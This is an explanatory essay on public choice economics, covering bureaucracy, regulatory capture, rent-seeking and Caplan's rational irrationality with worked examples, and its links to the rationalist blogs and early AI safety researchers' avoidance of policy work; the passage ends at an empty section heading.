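# Public choice economics and rationalist skepticism toward government

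## Public choice theory, George Mason University and the rationalist blogs

Public choice theory is the economic study of politics. Public choice economists assume that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives much as people in markets do, and they use that assumption to try to explain why governments do what they do. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did the most to found the field, at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Its best-known center since 1983 has been George Mason University, a public university in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, DC.

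Public choice theory also found a less likely audience in what is now called the rationalist community. Its readers and writers gathered around Overcoming Bias, a blog that the George Mason economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and from 2009 around its offshoot LessWrong. Hanson's main co-author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had already co-founded one of the first organizations to work on AI safety. Early AI safety researchers had close ties to the community. They mostly did technical research on how to build safe AI systems, and did little policy work aimed at changing what governments do about AI.

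People who look back on that choice often blame public choice economics, at least in part. Is the skepticism toward government justified, or do officials behave better than the theory predicts? And did the theory shape how early AI safety researchers felt about policy work, or did their attitude come from elsewhere, such as older libertarian reading or their beliefs about AI itself?

### Market failure and government failure

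A market failure occurs when people trade freely and sensibly but still miss an outcome that would have been better for them as a group. In the usual textbook example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is any good and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them off the market, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. Pollution is another example, since a factory's smoke harms people who had no part in buying or selling its products.

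Failures like these are easy to find because the standard for a perfect market is so high that no real market meets it. Arnold Kling (2007), in *So You Want to be a Masonomist*, calls the conditions "absurdly demanding": buyers must know everything about quality, managers must know everything about their workers' productivity, large firms can have no advantage from their size, and no cost or benefit can affect outsiders.

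For much of the twentieth century, economists who found a market failure tended to recommend that government correct it. According to a 2026 introduction to public choice on the economics website Econlib, this "public interest" approach assumed that people were selfish and poorly informed in markets but benevolent and well informed in public office. Few economists would have defended that as a description of actual officials, but it entered their analysis because nobody was modelling how officials behaved.

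Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, a short essay on the history of the field, replied by asking, "[F]ailure in comparison with what?" Economists had compared real markets with an imaginary government that would carry out every correction perfectly. Horwitz (2021), in *Political Problems Are Policy Problems*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the same point with a story about a king who auditions two singers for his court. The first is so bad that the king hires the second without hearing a note.

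So the economists needed a second concept, government failure, in which state action leaves people worse off than an available alternative would, because of the incentives or knowledge of those who act. Since the comparison is with available alternatives, falling short of an ideal is not enough to make a regulation a government failure or to justify regulating a market.

An early example is Tullock's 1959 paper about farmers voting on road repairs. Each farmer wants his own local road repaired at everyone's expense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 farmers and that each repair costs $100 but is worth only $60 to the farmer who lives on that road. No repair is worth doing. But if 51 farmers form a majority and vote to repair their own 51 roads, the bill is $5,100, or $51 for each of the 100 taxpayers. Each farmer in the majority comes out $9 ahead, while the other 49 pay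 $51 each and get nothing. As a group, the farmers have spent $5,100 on repairs worth $3,060. This happens because the voting rule lets the majority send part of the bill to other people, and it can happen without bribery, lying or any officials.

In 1978 Buchanan gave a lecture in Vienna titled "politics without romance", and the phrase stuck as a summary of public choice theory. The underlying principle, which Econlib calls behavioral symmetry, is that economists should assume people have the same mix of selfishness and public spirit in the legislature as in the shop. Buchanan did not mean that all politicians are crooks, though the phrase is easily heard that way. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whom Buchanan regarded as his most important forerunner, had complained in the 1890s about the double standard of assuming different motives in politics. Members of parliament, he wrote, care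 about the general welfare "neither more nor less" than their constituents do.

If the motives are the same, differences in behavior must come from the rules of the setting. A shopper who picks the wrong toaster is stuck with it, while a voter who picks the wrong candidate almost certainly hasn't changed who won. A firm that wastes money sees the loss in its accounts and may go under. The head of a government bureau gets much weaker feedback of that kind and has reasons to protect the bureau's budget and staff. Economists have worked out these arguments about voters and officials in far more detail.

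Critics have called public choice ideology presented as science. Buchanan replied that it corrected the scientific record by offsetting decades of work on market failure, and that it was not an anti-government creed. He conceded to those who think the theory too cynical that people in political roles may act "to a degree" for what they see as the general interest, and that the economic model of behavior loses some, but not all, of its predictive power when it is applied to politics instead of markets. How much it keeps is an empirical question, and the essay offers little evidence on it. Buchanan remarks that the hypothesis that money affects political behavior "has not been readily falsifiable empirically". He presumably meant that the data had not contradicted it, but if the hypothesis is hard to falsify, the data can't easily confirm it either.

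Buchanan still saw a role for government. He said that a theory that stopped at "politicians are like the rest of us" would be, in a phrase Econlib quotes, "a very empty type of theory". People also enter politics because they can gain from it together, for example through national defense, courts and disease control, which are hard to buy individually. He wanted to know which rules would let people get those gains without a majority exploiting everyone else, as it does in the roads example.

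### From Charlottesville to Fairfax

Buchanan came to study politics through his work on taxes. He recalls that after the Second World War, Western governments were allocating between a third and a half of everything their countries produced, while economists studied almost only markets. In 1949 he published a modest plea for economists who wrote about taxing and spending to look at how politics really works.

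At about the same time, Kenneth Arrow and Duncan Black, working separately, showed that majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose three voters are choosing among plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No plan beats both of the others, and whoever sets the order of the votes can get any result. Most readers took this as bad news for democracy. Buchanan, who worried about minorities that lose every time, rather liked it, because a majority that keeps changing can't permanently oppress the same minority.

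Wicksell had answered that worry by proposing that government act only with something close to unanimity, such as a five-sixths vote. Buchanan and Tullock adapted the idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the book that made their names. They distinguished ordinary politics, which consists of decisions made under the rules, from constitutional politics, which is the choice of the rules themselves. A simple majority is usually enough for the first, but the second requires broad agreement. The book was received well enough that in April 1963 the two men organized a small conference at the University of Virginia, which led to a society and a journal. They first named the society the Committee on Non-Market Decision-Making, but after several meetings the name was changed to "public choice".

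George Mason University's exhibit on its own history, *The Calculus of Achievement*, describes how the institution behind public choice theory moved around Virginia for a quarter of a century. In 1957 the University of Virginia, in Charlottesville, set up the Thomas Jefferson Center for Studies in Political Economy, with Buchanan on the faculty. In the late 1960s the university hired a new director who changed how the center taught economics, and in 1968 Buchanan left for Los Angeles. A year later he moved to Virginia Tech, where Tullock and other colleagues joined him in the new Center for Study of Public Choice. The center stayed there, in the former residence of the university's president, until 1983. Boettke, Clark and Kroencke, in a study of Buchanan as an academic entrepreneur, write that he had plenty of support at each of his three earlier universities but left all of them "feeling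 spurned".

George Mason had been an independent university for only eleven years. Its president, George W. Johnson, was recruiting faculty aggressively by promising them more control over their courses. Karen Vaughn, who chaired the economics department, and J. Wade Gilley, a vice president, persuaded Buchanan to bring the entire center. The newcomers doubled the size of the department. George Mason was still a little-known commuter school when Buchanan won the Nobel Prize in economics in October 1986, three years after the move. Johnson said, "[W]e are basking in his reflective glory".

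Another market-friendly tradition arrived at George Mason around the same time as public choice. Richard Fink, then a professor at Rutgers, brought his Center for the Study of Market Processes there in 1980. According to the Mercatus Center's *History and Timeline*, this was the start of what is now Mercatus, a research center that draws on Friedrich Hayek as well as on Buchanan. This makes later influence harder to trace, because someone who picked up a distrust of government from a George Mason economist may have got it from Buchanan's theory, from Hayek's arguments about what planners can't know, or from the general mood of the place.

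### The bloggers

By 2007 outsiders knew the department mainly through its blogs. Kling, who taught one course there as an adjunct, coined "Masonomics" for the shared outlook and called Buchanan its "gray eminence". Four of the department's economists matter for the rationalists.

Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok write Marginal Revolution, one of the most widely read economics blogs. Tabarrok now also leads the Center for Study of Public Choice. Bryan Caplan blogged alongside Kling at Econlib and later started his own blog, Bet On It. His book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) blames bad policy more on the public's mistaken beliefs than on the politicians it elects.

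The fourth, Robin Hanson, took an unusual route into economics. His George Mason University faculty biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science. Since 1988 he has worked on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He also proposed "futarchy", a form of government that would use such markets to choose policies. His research interests range from health care to interstellar colonization, and only a few of them are strictly public choice. But the Center for Study of Public Choice lists all four men among its faculty and links to Overcoming Bias as one of its blogs.

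Kling's essay openly cheers for the George Mason economists, but it also records how their outlook felt from close by. He writes that economists at the University of Chicago hold that markets work well and so we should use them, while economists at MIT hold that markets fail and so we should use government. The George Mason position is "Markets fail. Use markets." The used-car problem, for instance, is a business opportunity, and entrepreneurs have met it with warranties, inspections and vehicle history reports. Kling adds that the group worries much more about government failure than about market failure. This goes well beyond Buchanan's essay, in which he asked economists to compare two imperfect arrangements case by case. The group Kling describes already expects to know how the comparison will come out. Rationalists call such a belief, held before looking at the evidence in the case at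 hand, a prior.

### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and MIRI

The first post on Overcoming Bias seems to date from November 20, 2006, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began. Three days later, a small blog announced the launch under the headline *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006). Several of the founding contributors were transhumanists, who want to use technology to push human abilities past their present limits. Overcoming Bias was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also contributed to the blog.

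Hanson's statement of purpose was about how people can form true beliefs when they tend toward overconfidence, wishful thinking and the comfortable belief that they have already corrected for both. Politics was not the blog's subject. The LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists psychology, statistics, decision theory and microeconomics among the blog's common topics, with "a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". Readers who came for the cognitive biases would therefore have encountered economics too. Contact also ran in the other direction. In March 2007, four months after the blog's launch, Caplan quoted Yudkowsky on his own blog, probably for the first time.

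A few dozen people wrote for Overcoming Bias, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. In late 2008 they argued there at length about hard takeoff, the idea that an AI could improve itself very quickly from roughly human to far superhuman ability. Yudkowsky thought it likely and Hanson did not. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a new site seeded with his old posts, where anyone could contribute and readers voted posts up or down. It was open for posting by March 5. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, apart from a period in 2012 when Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him. The split was friendly, and the older blog was still described on LessWrong as its "sister site".

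Yudkowsky had been running SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI, and the quality of the arguments there exasperated him. According to Deku-shrub's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried to make progress on AI safety by himself, found that too slow, and decided to write about rationality to teach people the thinking skills they would need before they could help.

Yudkowsky wanted help for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had founded with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, six years before Overcoming Bias began. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that giving such a system human values would be a serious problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that.

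From outside, the blogs and the institute looked like one thing. In June 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell published a post about the institute, *Singularity Summit* (2010), whose author said they knew the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. LessWrong did have ties to the institute. Its description of itself at the time, reproduced in the blog post *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011), named both the Singularity Institute and the Oxford institute as associates. In 2013 MIRI published the argument over hard takeoff as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with Hanson, the George Mason economist, named first on the cover.

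The dates complicate the claim that economists taught AI researchers to distrust the state. Yudkowsky wrote his first essay on superhuman AI in 1996, ten years before he shared a blog with Hanson, and he was posting to transhumanist mailing lists well before he founded the institute. Any views he held about government in those years didn't come from Overcoming Bias. The same can't be said of most of the people who joined him after 2006, since many of them arrived through the blogs. MIRI's short history of itself mentions no policy work before 2023, though it may well be incomplete. That year its staff began to appear at major political forums, and in 2025 its governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

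## The case that officials and regulators serve themselves

Economists had specific reasons to distrust government, whether or not they were the ones who taught early AI safety researchers to distrust it. They worked out most of those reasons between 1965 and 1983, before rationalist blogs existed, and several of the most important authors never worked at Buchanan's center. Their arguments start from different assumptions and don't all predict the same kind of failure.

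### Bureaus that grow too large

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, argued that the head of a government bureau tries to maximize its total budget. William Niskanen was then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. He listed what a bureau head might care about, including salary, perks, reputation, power and ease of managing the bureau, and argued that all of it rises with the budget. Even an official who only wants to do good in the job wants more money to do it with, and Niskanen remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets.

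His other assumption is that a bureau usually offers the legislature a whole program in return for a whole budget, unlike a shop, which lets customers choose how many units to buy. If legislators must take the offer or leave it, the bureau has the power of a very tough monopolist. The offer works only if the bureau's staff know something that legislators don't. As the economist David Friedman explains the model in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the staff know what each level of output would cost, while legislators know only what it is worth to them. The staff can therefore exaggerate the cost of doing less.

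Suppose the legislature values Q units of output at aQ − bQ² dollars, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and every unit costs c dollars to produce. One more unit is worth a − 2bQ. Output is efficient when that value equals c, which happens at (a − c)/2b. The legislature will pay at most the full value, aQ − bQ², so a bureau chief who wants the largest budget expands output until that payment only just covers the cost, cQ. Output is then (a − c)/b, twice the efficient level.

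With a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, the efficient output is 20 units, which are worth $1,600 and cost $1,200, leaving a surplus of $400. The bureau instead produces 40 units, which are worth $2,400 and cost $2,400. The extra 20 units cost $1,200 but are worth only $800, so they wipe out the surplus. Legislators would much rather buy 20 units for $1,200, but nobody offers them that, and they don't know it is possible.

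This bureau produces too many units, but it produces all 40 at the lowest possible cost. In the model, a bureau spends more than it needs to on each unit when the service is cheap relative to its value (here, when a is more than 2c). If each unit cost $30 instead of $60, the chief would get the largest budget by offering 50 units, worth $2,500, because the legislature puts no value on a fifty-first. Those units would cost only $1,500 to produce, so the staff would have another $1,000 to spend and no reason to find out how little the job could cost.

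Niskanen also compared a bureau with private firms facing the same demand and costs. In his example, a competitive industry produces 100 units, a private monopoly 50, and a bureau about 167, so replacing the monopoly with a bureau changes output from too little to too much. The bureau's suppliers get nearly three times the surplus they would under competition, and Niskanen expected them and the bureau itself to be the main supporters of continuing the bureau "or a war".

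Niskanen's remedies were less anti-government than one might expect. He suggested letting bureaus compete with each other, paying senior officials more for delivering the same output on a smaller budget, or hiring private firms to do the work. He also proposed testing the model by comparing bureaus with similar private firms, but admitted that good tests would be hard to find. When he later turned the theory into a book, he concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast.

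The weak point is the assumption that the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, let the legislature bargain. They found that budget-maximizing officials then don't necessarily produce too much, and that competition and privatization don't necessarily help. In the example above, a committee might learn from a rival agency or an auditor that 20 units cost $1,200, and it could then refuse to pay for 40. Output doubles in the extreme case, where the bureau chief wants the largest possible budget and legislators know nothing about costs and can't push back.

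### Few winners, many losers

Niskanen's model fits an agency that runs hospitals or buys tanks better than one that writes rules. A regulator's budget is usually small compared with the costs its rules impose on others, and it doesn't include those costs. Whom a regulator's rules favor therefore matters more than the size of its budget.

The economist Mancur Olson gave half of the answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a book about why some groups organize and others don't. If everyone in a group benefits from a favorable law whether or not they helped to pass it, each member does best by letting the others do the work. A small group can often overcome this problem because one member may gain enough to pay for the lobbying alone. In a very large group, each person's share is tiny, and nobody notices who didn't help. Such a group can encourage people to contribute by offering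 benefits only to those who do, but it has to be organized already to offer them.

Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $3 and gives each of 1,000 firms $200,000. The public loses $300 million and the firms gain $200 million, so the country is $100 million worse off. If everyone knew the figures and voted on that rule alone, it would lose by about 100,000 to one. But reading about the rule for half an hour probably takes more than $3 worth of a person's time. If each firm gives 5 percent of its gain to a trade association, the association has $10 million to spend. The losers could match that by giving ten cents each, but collecting ten cents from a stranger costs more than ten cents. Public choice economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

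The University of Chicago economist George Stigler applied the idea to regulation in 1971. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces his reasoning back to Olson: producers are a more compact group than their customers, so they organize better and win. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase in the article.

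Stigler argued that a powerful industry would rather have the government keep rivals out than give it cash, because cash attracts newcomers who take a share of it. This was his explanation for US quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have done equally well with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had let in no new major carriers between its creation in 1938 and the time he was writing. Industries also want the state to fix prices and hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine.

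Politicians grant industries favors because they need votes and money, which industries can supply. A legislator who refuses favors to ten large industries makes determined enemies of all ten, while the people who would have paid slightly more for sugar or air travel don't organize to support him. Stigler therefore thought it pointless to scold regulators. He compared economists' repeated criticism of the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring the railroads to criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries.

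For evidence, Stigler used state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck only 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where rail hauls were longer, since trucks were less of a threat to railroads on long hauls. Limits were also looser where the roads were better. That result looks like regulation in the public interest, since heavy trucks do less damage to good roads, and Stigler included road quality to capture the public's concern about damage. His other test, of when states began to license 11 occupations, gave weaker results. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, although all nine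 were in the direction he expected.

This is thin support for "as a rule". A critic writing on ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary put overclaiming first in a list of five core weaknesses. Later work by Stigler's Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman is easier to defend. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* treats his 1976 paper, "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation", as the culmination of his research on how regulators make decisions. In Peltzman's model, an official wants political support from both producers and consumers. Higher prices please producers but lose votes among everyone else, so the official usually settles on a price that benefits the industry but is lower than a monopolist would charge.

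Peltzman also argued that a rule can do good overall and still protect existing firms, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can afford it more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying pushed many smaller banks out of the market. Stigler had found that oil import quotas favored small firms instead. The smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest got only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than their share of output would give them in a market. Firms in the same industry can therefore have different interests, and capture theory alone isn't enough to predict which of them will benefit.

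Olson's link between a group's size and its weakness doesn't always hold either. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, note that it depends on how much effort contributing takes. If a small first contribution takes each member almost no effort and further contributions get steadily harder, everyone does a little, and a larger group does more in total. Signing a petition is that easy, but finding out that an obscure rule exists usually isn't, and in the example above most people would never learn that they were losing $3.

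### The cost of competing for favors

The rule in that example destroys $100 million, because the firms gain less than the public loses. That figure is correct only if the firms did nothing to get their $200 million. Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, noticed that it is wrong when firms have to fight for their favors.

Economists in the 1950s estimated that monopolies do surprisingly little harm. Arnold Harberger's 1954 estimate for the United States was 0.07 percent of national product. He and others counted only the sales that high prices prevented, and treated the monopolist's profit as a transfer from customers to owners, with no loss to society as a whole. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, looks back at his 1967 reply. A firm that can make a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to get rid of its rivals will spend the $99. Its accounts will show a profit of $1,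 but the $99 of effort will have produced nothing that anyone wanted. Theft is similar, because the stolen money still exists, but the burglar's time and the victim's locks could have gone to better uses.

Two journals rejected Tullock's paper as wrong, and a third rejected it in a letter signed by Stigler, on the grounds that its ideas were already well known. Tullock published it in a journal that few people read. In 1974 Anne Krueger, who apparently hadn't seen the paper, made much the same argument about import licenses in India and Turkey and named the activity rent-seeking.

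In 1980 Tullock modelled lobbying as a lottery, in which every dollar buys a ticket, to work out how much people will spend. Suppose the prize is worth V, and one rival spends x while the others together spend S. That rival wins with probability x/(x + S), so the expected profit is Vx/(x + S) − x. Another dollar raises expected winnings by VS/(x + S)², so the rival keeps spending until that amount falls to one dollar. If n equal rivals each spend x, then S = (n − 1)x, and solving the condition gives x = V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

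Four companies competing for a license worth $100 million would therefore spend $18.75 million each, or $75 million in total. This is rational for each company, because a one-in-four chance at $100 million leaves it $6.25 million ahead on average. A company that cut its spending to $10 million while the other three didn't would win only about 15 percent of the time, and its average gain would fall to $5.1 million. With two companies the total would be $50 million, and with ten it would be $90 million. Hillman and Long show that if the biggest spender always won, instead of just having the best odds, equal rivals would together spend the full value of the prize on average, however many there were.

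These totals are easy to misuse, partly because rivals are rarely equal. In the lottery version, if the license is worth $100 million to one company and $25 million to its only competitor, together they spend only $20 million. Also, spending is a social waste only when it pays for lawyers, lobbyists and glossy reports that do nobody else any good. A bribe by itself only transfers money, although people may then compete for jobs that let them collect bribes.

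Tullock thought that people spend much less on rent-seeking than you would expect from the size of the available favors. Hillman and Long give his two explanations. First, lobbies mostly seek benefits that all their members share, so the members free-ride on each other, and Olson's problem in this case protects the public. Second, democratic politicians can't openly give money away, so they have to hide their favors. In Tullock's example, a city that wants to reward its bus drivers can't pay them to do nothing, so it has them drive nearly empty buses on pointless routes. Having to hide favors discourages some lobbying, but it also wastes the buses. Economists rely on models because nobody can normally observe the total spent on a contest. The $75 million is what four rivals would spend if the model's conditions held.

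### Blame for visible harm

An official who never meets a lobbyist and doesn't care about the budget can still have an incentive to be too cautious. If a regulator allows a dangerous product, the victims can be identified, their families can sue, and legislators can hold hearings. If the regulator forbids a product that would have saved lives, the people who die mostly die of conditions they already had, and their families may never learn that there was an alternative.

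A product that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 200, again with invented numbers, would save 800 lives a year on balance. But if an official expects ten times as much blame for a death the product causes as for a death it would have prevented, allowing it brings 2,000 units of blame and forbidding it brings 1,000. An official who wants to keep the job therefore forbids it, and would approve it only if it prevented more than ten deaths for each one it caused. The US Food and Drug Administration is the usual example. Unlike most people affected by slow drug approvals, the AIDS activists who protested there in 1988, pictured by Chicago Booth, knew what they were waiting for.

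Fear of blame makes regulators too strict, while a captured regulator may be too lenient, or strict only with newcomers. Combining the two explanations makes the theory harder to test, because any strict decision can be put down to blame and any lenient one to capture. To predict anything, one has to say beforehand which pressure should be stronger, for example by asking how easily people can trace the harm to the product and how well the firms and victims can organize. Where harm is slow and has many causes, as with some kinds of pollution, an official may permit too much without being blamed.

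### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal agency that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to save the country billions by teaching regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he writes that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of expensive rules.

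He had assumed that regulators were trying to keep society's costs down and doing it badly, but he began to assume that they were keeping down their own. He listed "the cost of making a mistake", the cost of enforcement, and the cost of annoying legislators among these. This made sense of rules that had baffled him. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have cut pollution just as much for far less money. But a uniform rule is easy for an inspector to check, and it sounds fair.

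"Bootleggers and Baptists" takes its title from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer. Yandle thought interest groups do best when they can attach themselves to a real public concern. This fills a gap in Stigler's account. A thousand firms that openly asked for $200 million would embarrass any politician who helped them, but they would have a much easier time if some of the public sincerely wanted the rule for other reasons.

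The theory is most useful for predicting the details of a law. Bootleggers don't want people to stop drinking, so they favor a law that closes bars without reducing the demand for alcohol. A reader who suspects such a coalition can look for provisions that keep competitors out but do little for the law's stated purpose.

The bootleggers and Baptists theory is much better at explaining who supports a law than at showing that the law does more harm than good. Alcohol does harm people, and the Baptists may be right to oppose Sunday sales even if bootleggers profit from the ban. A safety rule can benefit large companies and still prevent accidents. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his original theory "perhaps novel but crude", which seems fair.

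Yandle was also less gloomy than many who borrow his phrase. He thought that full-scale deregulation would be rare, but that new technology, shifting prices or better information could turn those who benefit from a regulation against it. By 1983 this had already happened with airlines. He also thought individual officials mattered, among them Alfred Kahn, who had run the Civil Aeronautics Board. Twelve years earlier, Stigler had used the same agency to show how diligently regulators keep newcomers out.

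### From interests to expected failure

In his essay *Public Choice: The Normative Core*, the George Mason economist Bryan Caplan argues that economists giving advice should treat the standard textbook analysis of a policy as an upper bound on how well government can do. To predict how well it will really do, he says, they must look at how governments have done in the past. For example, a textbook might recommend a tax on pollution equal to the harm it causes. Caplan would first want to know what governments do when they get the power to set such taxes.

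Caplan illustrates this with an argument he had as a graduate student. He kept telling a junior professor about antitrust cases in which the government had made competition worse. The professor said he cared about what government was going to do, not what it had done. Caplan asked whether the past wasn't the best guide to the future, and the professor answered, "By that standard, government should never do anything." Caplan replied, "Not really, but OK!"

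Horwitz makes a similar demand in his column for Reason, that a regulation be judged only in the form the political process will produce. He argues persuasively that someone who says a regulation would improve matters, but doesn't trust politicians to get it right, doesn't really believe that it would improve matters.

But the steps in this argument aren't equally strong. Officials have their own interests, which sometimes pull them away from the best policy in the ways that Niskanen, Stigler and the others describe, so real policies will usually be worse than the best possible ones. Even someone who doubts a particular model can reasonably accept this. The skeptic then concludes that a real policy will probably be worse than no policy, but that doesn't follow from anything said so far.

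Suppose a perfect pollution tax would be worth $100 million a year. Lobbying and timid officials might reduce that to $40 million, which would still make the tax worth having, or turn it into a $40 million loss. The mechanisms are good reasons to expect less than $100 million, but we can't tell from them whether the tax would produce a net gain or a loss. Even Niskanen's bureau, at its worst, only uses up the surplus and leaves the legislature as well off as it would be with no bureau. The rule that enriched 1,000 firms did leave the country poorer, but only because its costs were assumed to be larger than its gains.

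Some popular versions skip over this. In a 2024 Econlib post, Pierre Lemieux moves within a few lines from assuming that officials pursue their own interests to claiming that government failures are "generally worse" for most people than market failures. He may be right, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Caplan does better because he argues that the evidence should come from government's record, but his essay includes little of that record. He mentions "quite a few famously anti-competitive antitrust decisions", and famous decisions are a poor sample because few people remember the cases that went well. A proper count would include routine successes and compare each policy with what would have happened without it. Anyone making that count would also have to decide which record is relevant. For a new rule on drug safety, it could be the record of past drug rules, of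 all federal regulation, or of everything governments do. Caplan mostly writes about "government" in general, which gives him plenty of cases but makes many of them only loosely relevant to any particular proposal. He also blames much of the bad record on voters, and if he is right, officials who served the public faithfully would still produce bad policy.

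## The case that voters, not officials, are the source of bad policy

In most arguments about captured regulators and oversized bureaus, voters matter only because they aren't paying attention. Anthony Downs explained this inattention in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about politics takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who studies the candidates for weeks usually gets the same government as if they had flipped a coin. Ten years later, Gordon Tullock named this "rational ignorance", which is rational in the sense that staying uninformed isn't a mistake for a voter who considers only their own interests.

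Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) documents voters' ignorance with surveys in which about half of Americans knew that each state has two senators, and only a quarter knew the length of a senator's term. During the 1992 presidential campaign, 86 percent knew the name of the Bush family's dog, while 15 percent knew that both candidates supported the death penalty.

### Why ignorance alone might do little harm

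Many economists and political scientists came to think that voters' ignorance hardly matters, because random mistakes cancel out. Suppose 10 million people vote and only 1 percent of them know anything about the two candidates. The other 9.9 million choose at random and split almost evenly, with a typical gap of about 3,000 votes. If the 100,000 informed voters prefer the better candidate by 60 to 40, they give her a lead of 20,000, and she wins. Economists call this the miracle of aggregation. It does happen outside elections. Caplan mentions a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 entries was off by only one pound.

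But a slight bias among uninformed voters can undo the miracle. If they favor the worse candidate by 51 to 49, he leads among them by 198,000 votes and wins even if all 100,000 informed voters oppose him. So whether voters' mistakes lean in one direction matters much more than how little they know.

Caplan adds that voters' ignorance is a poor explanation for the failures that public choice economists usually complain about. He borrows much of this argument from the economist Donald Wittman, who defends democracy. People who know nothing about cars still don't believe everything a used-car salesman tells them, and ignorant voters can be just as wary of politicians. In Caplan's example, four of ten proposed programs would make the typical voter $100 better off, and the other six would take $100 from him and give it to an interest group. The average program costs him $20, so if he can't tell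 them apart he should oppose all ten. Sensible voters who knew they were ignorant would therefore choose too little government, so ignorance alone can't explain why they would choose too much.

### A false belief for a tenth of a cent

Caplan calls his own explanation rational irrationality. People enjoy some beliefs more than others, whether or not they are true. A nationalist likes to think that foreign goods are overpriced junk, and a surgeon may like to think that he operates well while drunk. The surgeon would lose his career by acting on his belief, so he has a strong reason to reconsider it. Caplan argues that people are more irrational when they lose less by it, just as they buy more of a good when its price falls.

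Voting on a false belief costs the voter very little. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election and would personally lose $10,000 if the worse side won. The average cost of that vote is $10,000 divided by 10 million, or a tenth of a cent. Someone who makes a $10,000 mistake when buying a house loses the entire $10,000.

The vote costs other people far more than it costs the voter. If the bad policy would cost each of 100 million people $10,000, that one vote has an expected total cost to them of $100,000. Caplan compares this to air pollution. A driver hardly notices the effect of his own exhaust on the air he breathes, but a million drivers who reason this way end up with filthy air.

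Rational ignorance and rational irrationality are easy to confuse, since in both cases people get things wrong because they don't benefit from being right. But a rationally ignorant person gets tired of looking for the truth, while a rationally irrational one avoids it. Caplan distinguishes them by whether the errors are systematic. A commuter who only lacked information would underestimate the traffic on some days and overestimate it on others, so one who underestimates it every day is refusing to learn.

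His best example comes from his own classroom. Students get angry when he tells them that excessive wages cause unemployment, but when they apply for jobs, they don't ask for a million dollars a year, because they understand that an employer would hire someone else. He also describes two branches of Jainism that disagree about whether religious duty requires nudity; the branch in the colder north decided that it doesn't.

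Caplan admits that a series of examples won't prove him right. The theory also explains why voters can hold false beliefs with little harm to themselves, but not which false beliefs they will choose, or whether they will choose any. Being wrong about the age of the earth does most people no harm either, yet many get it right. Caplan accepts that theories of irrationality need "discipline from the empirics of public opinion", so most of his case rests on survey data.

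### The survey of the public and the economists

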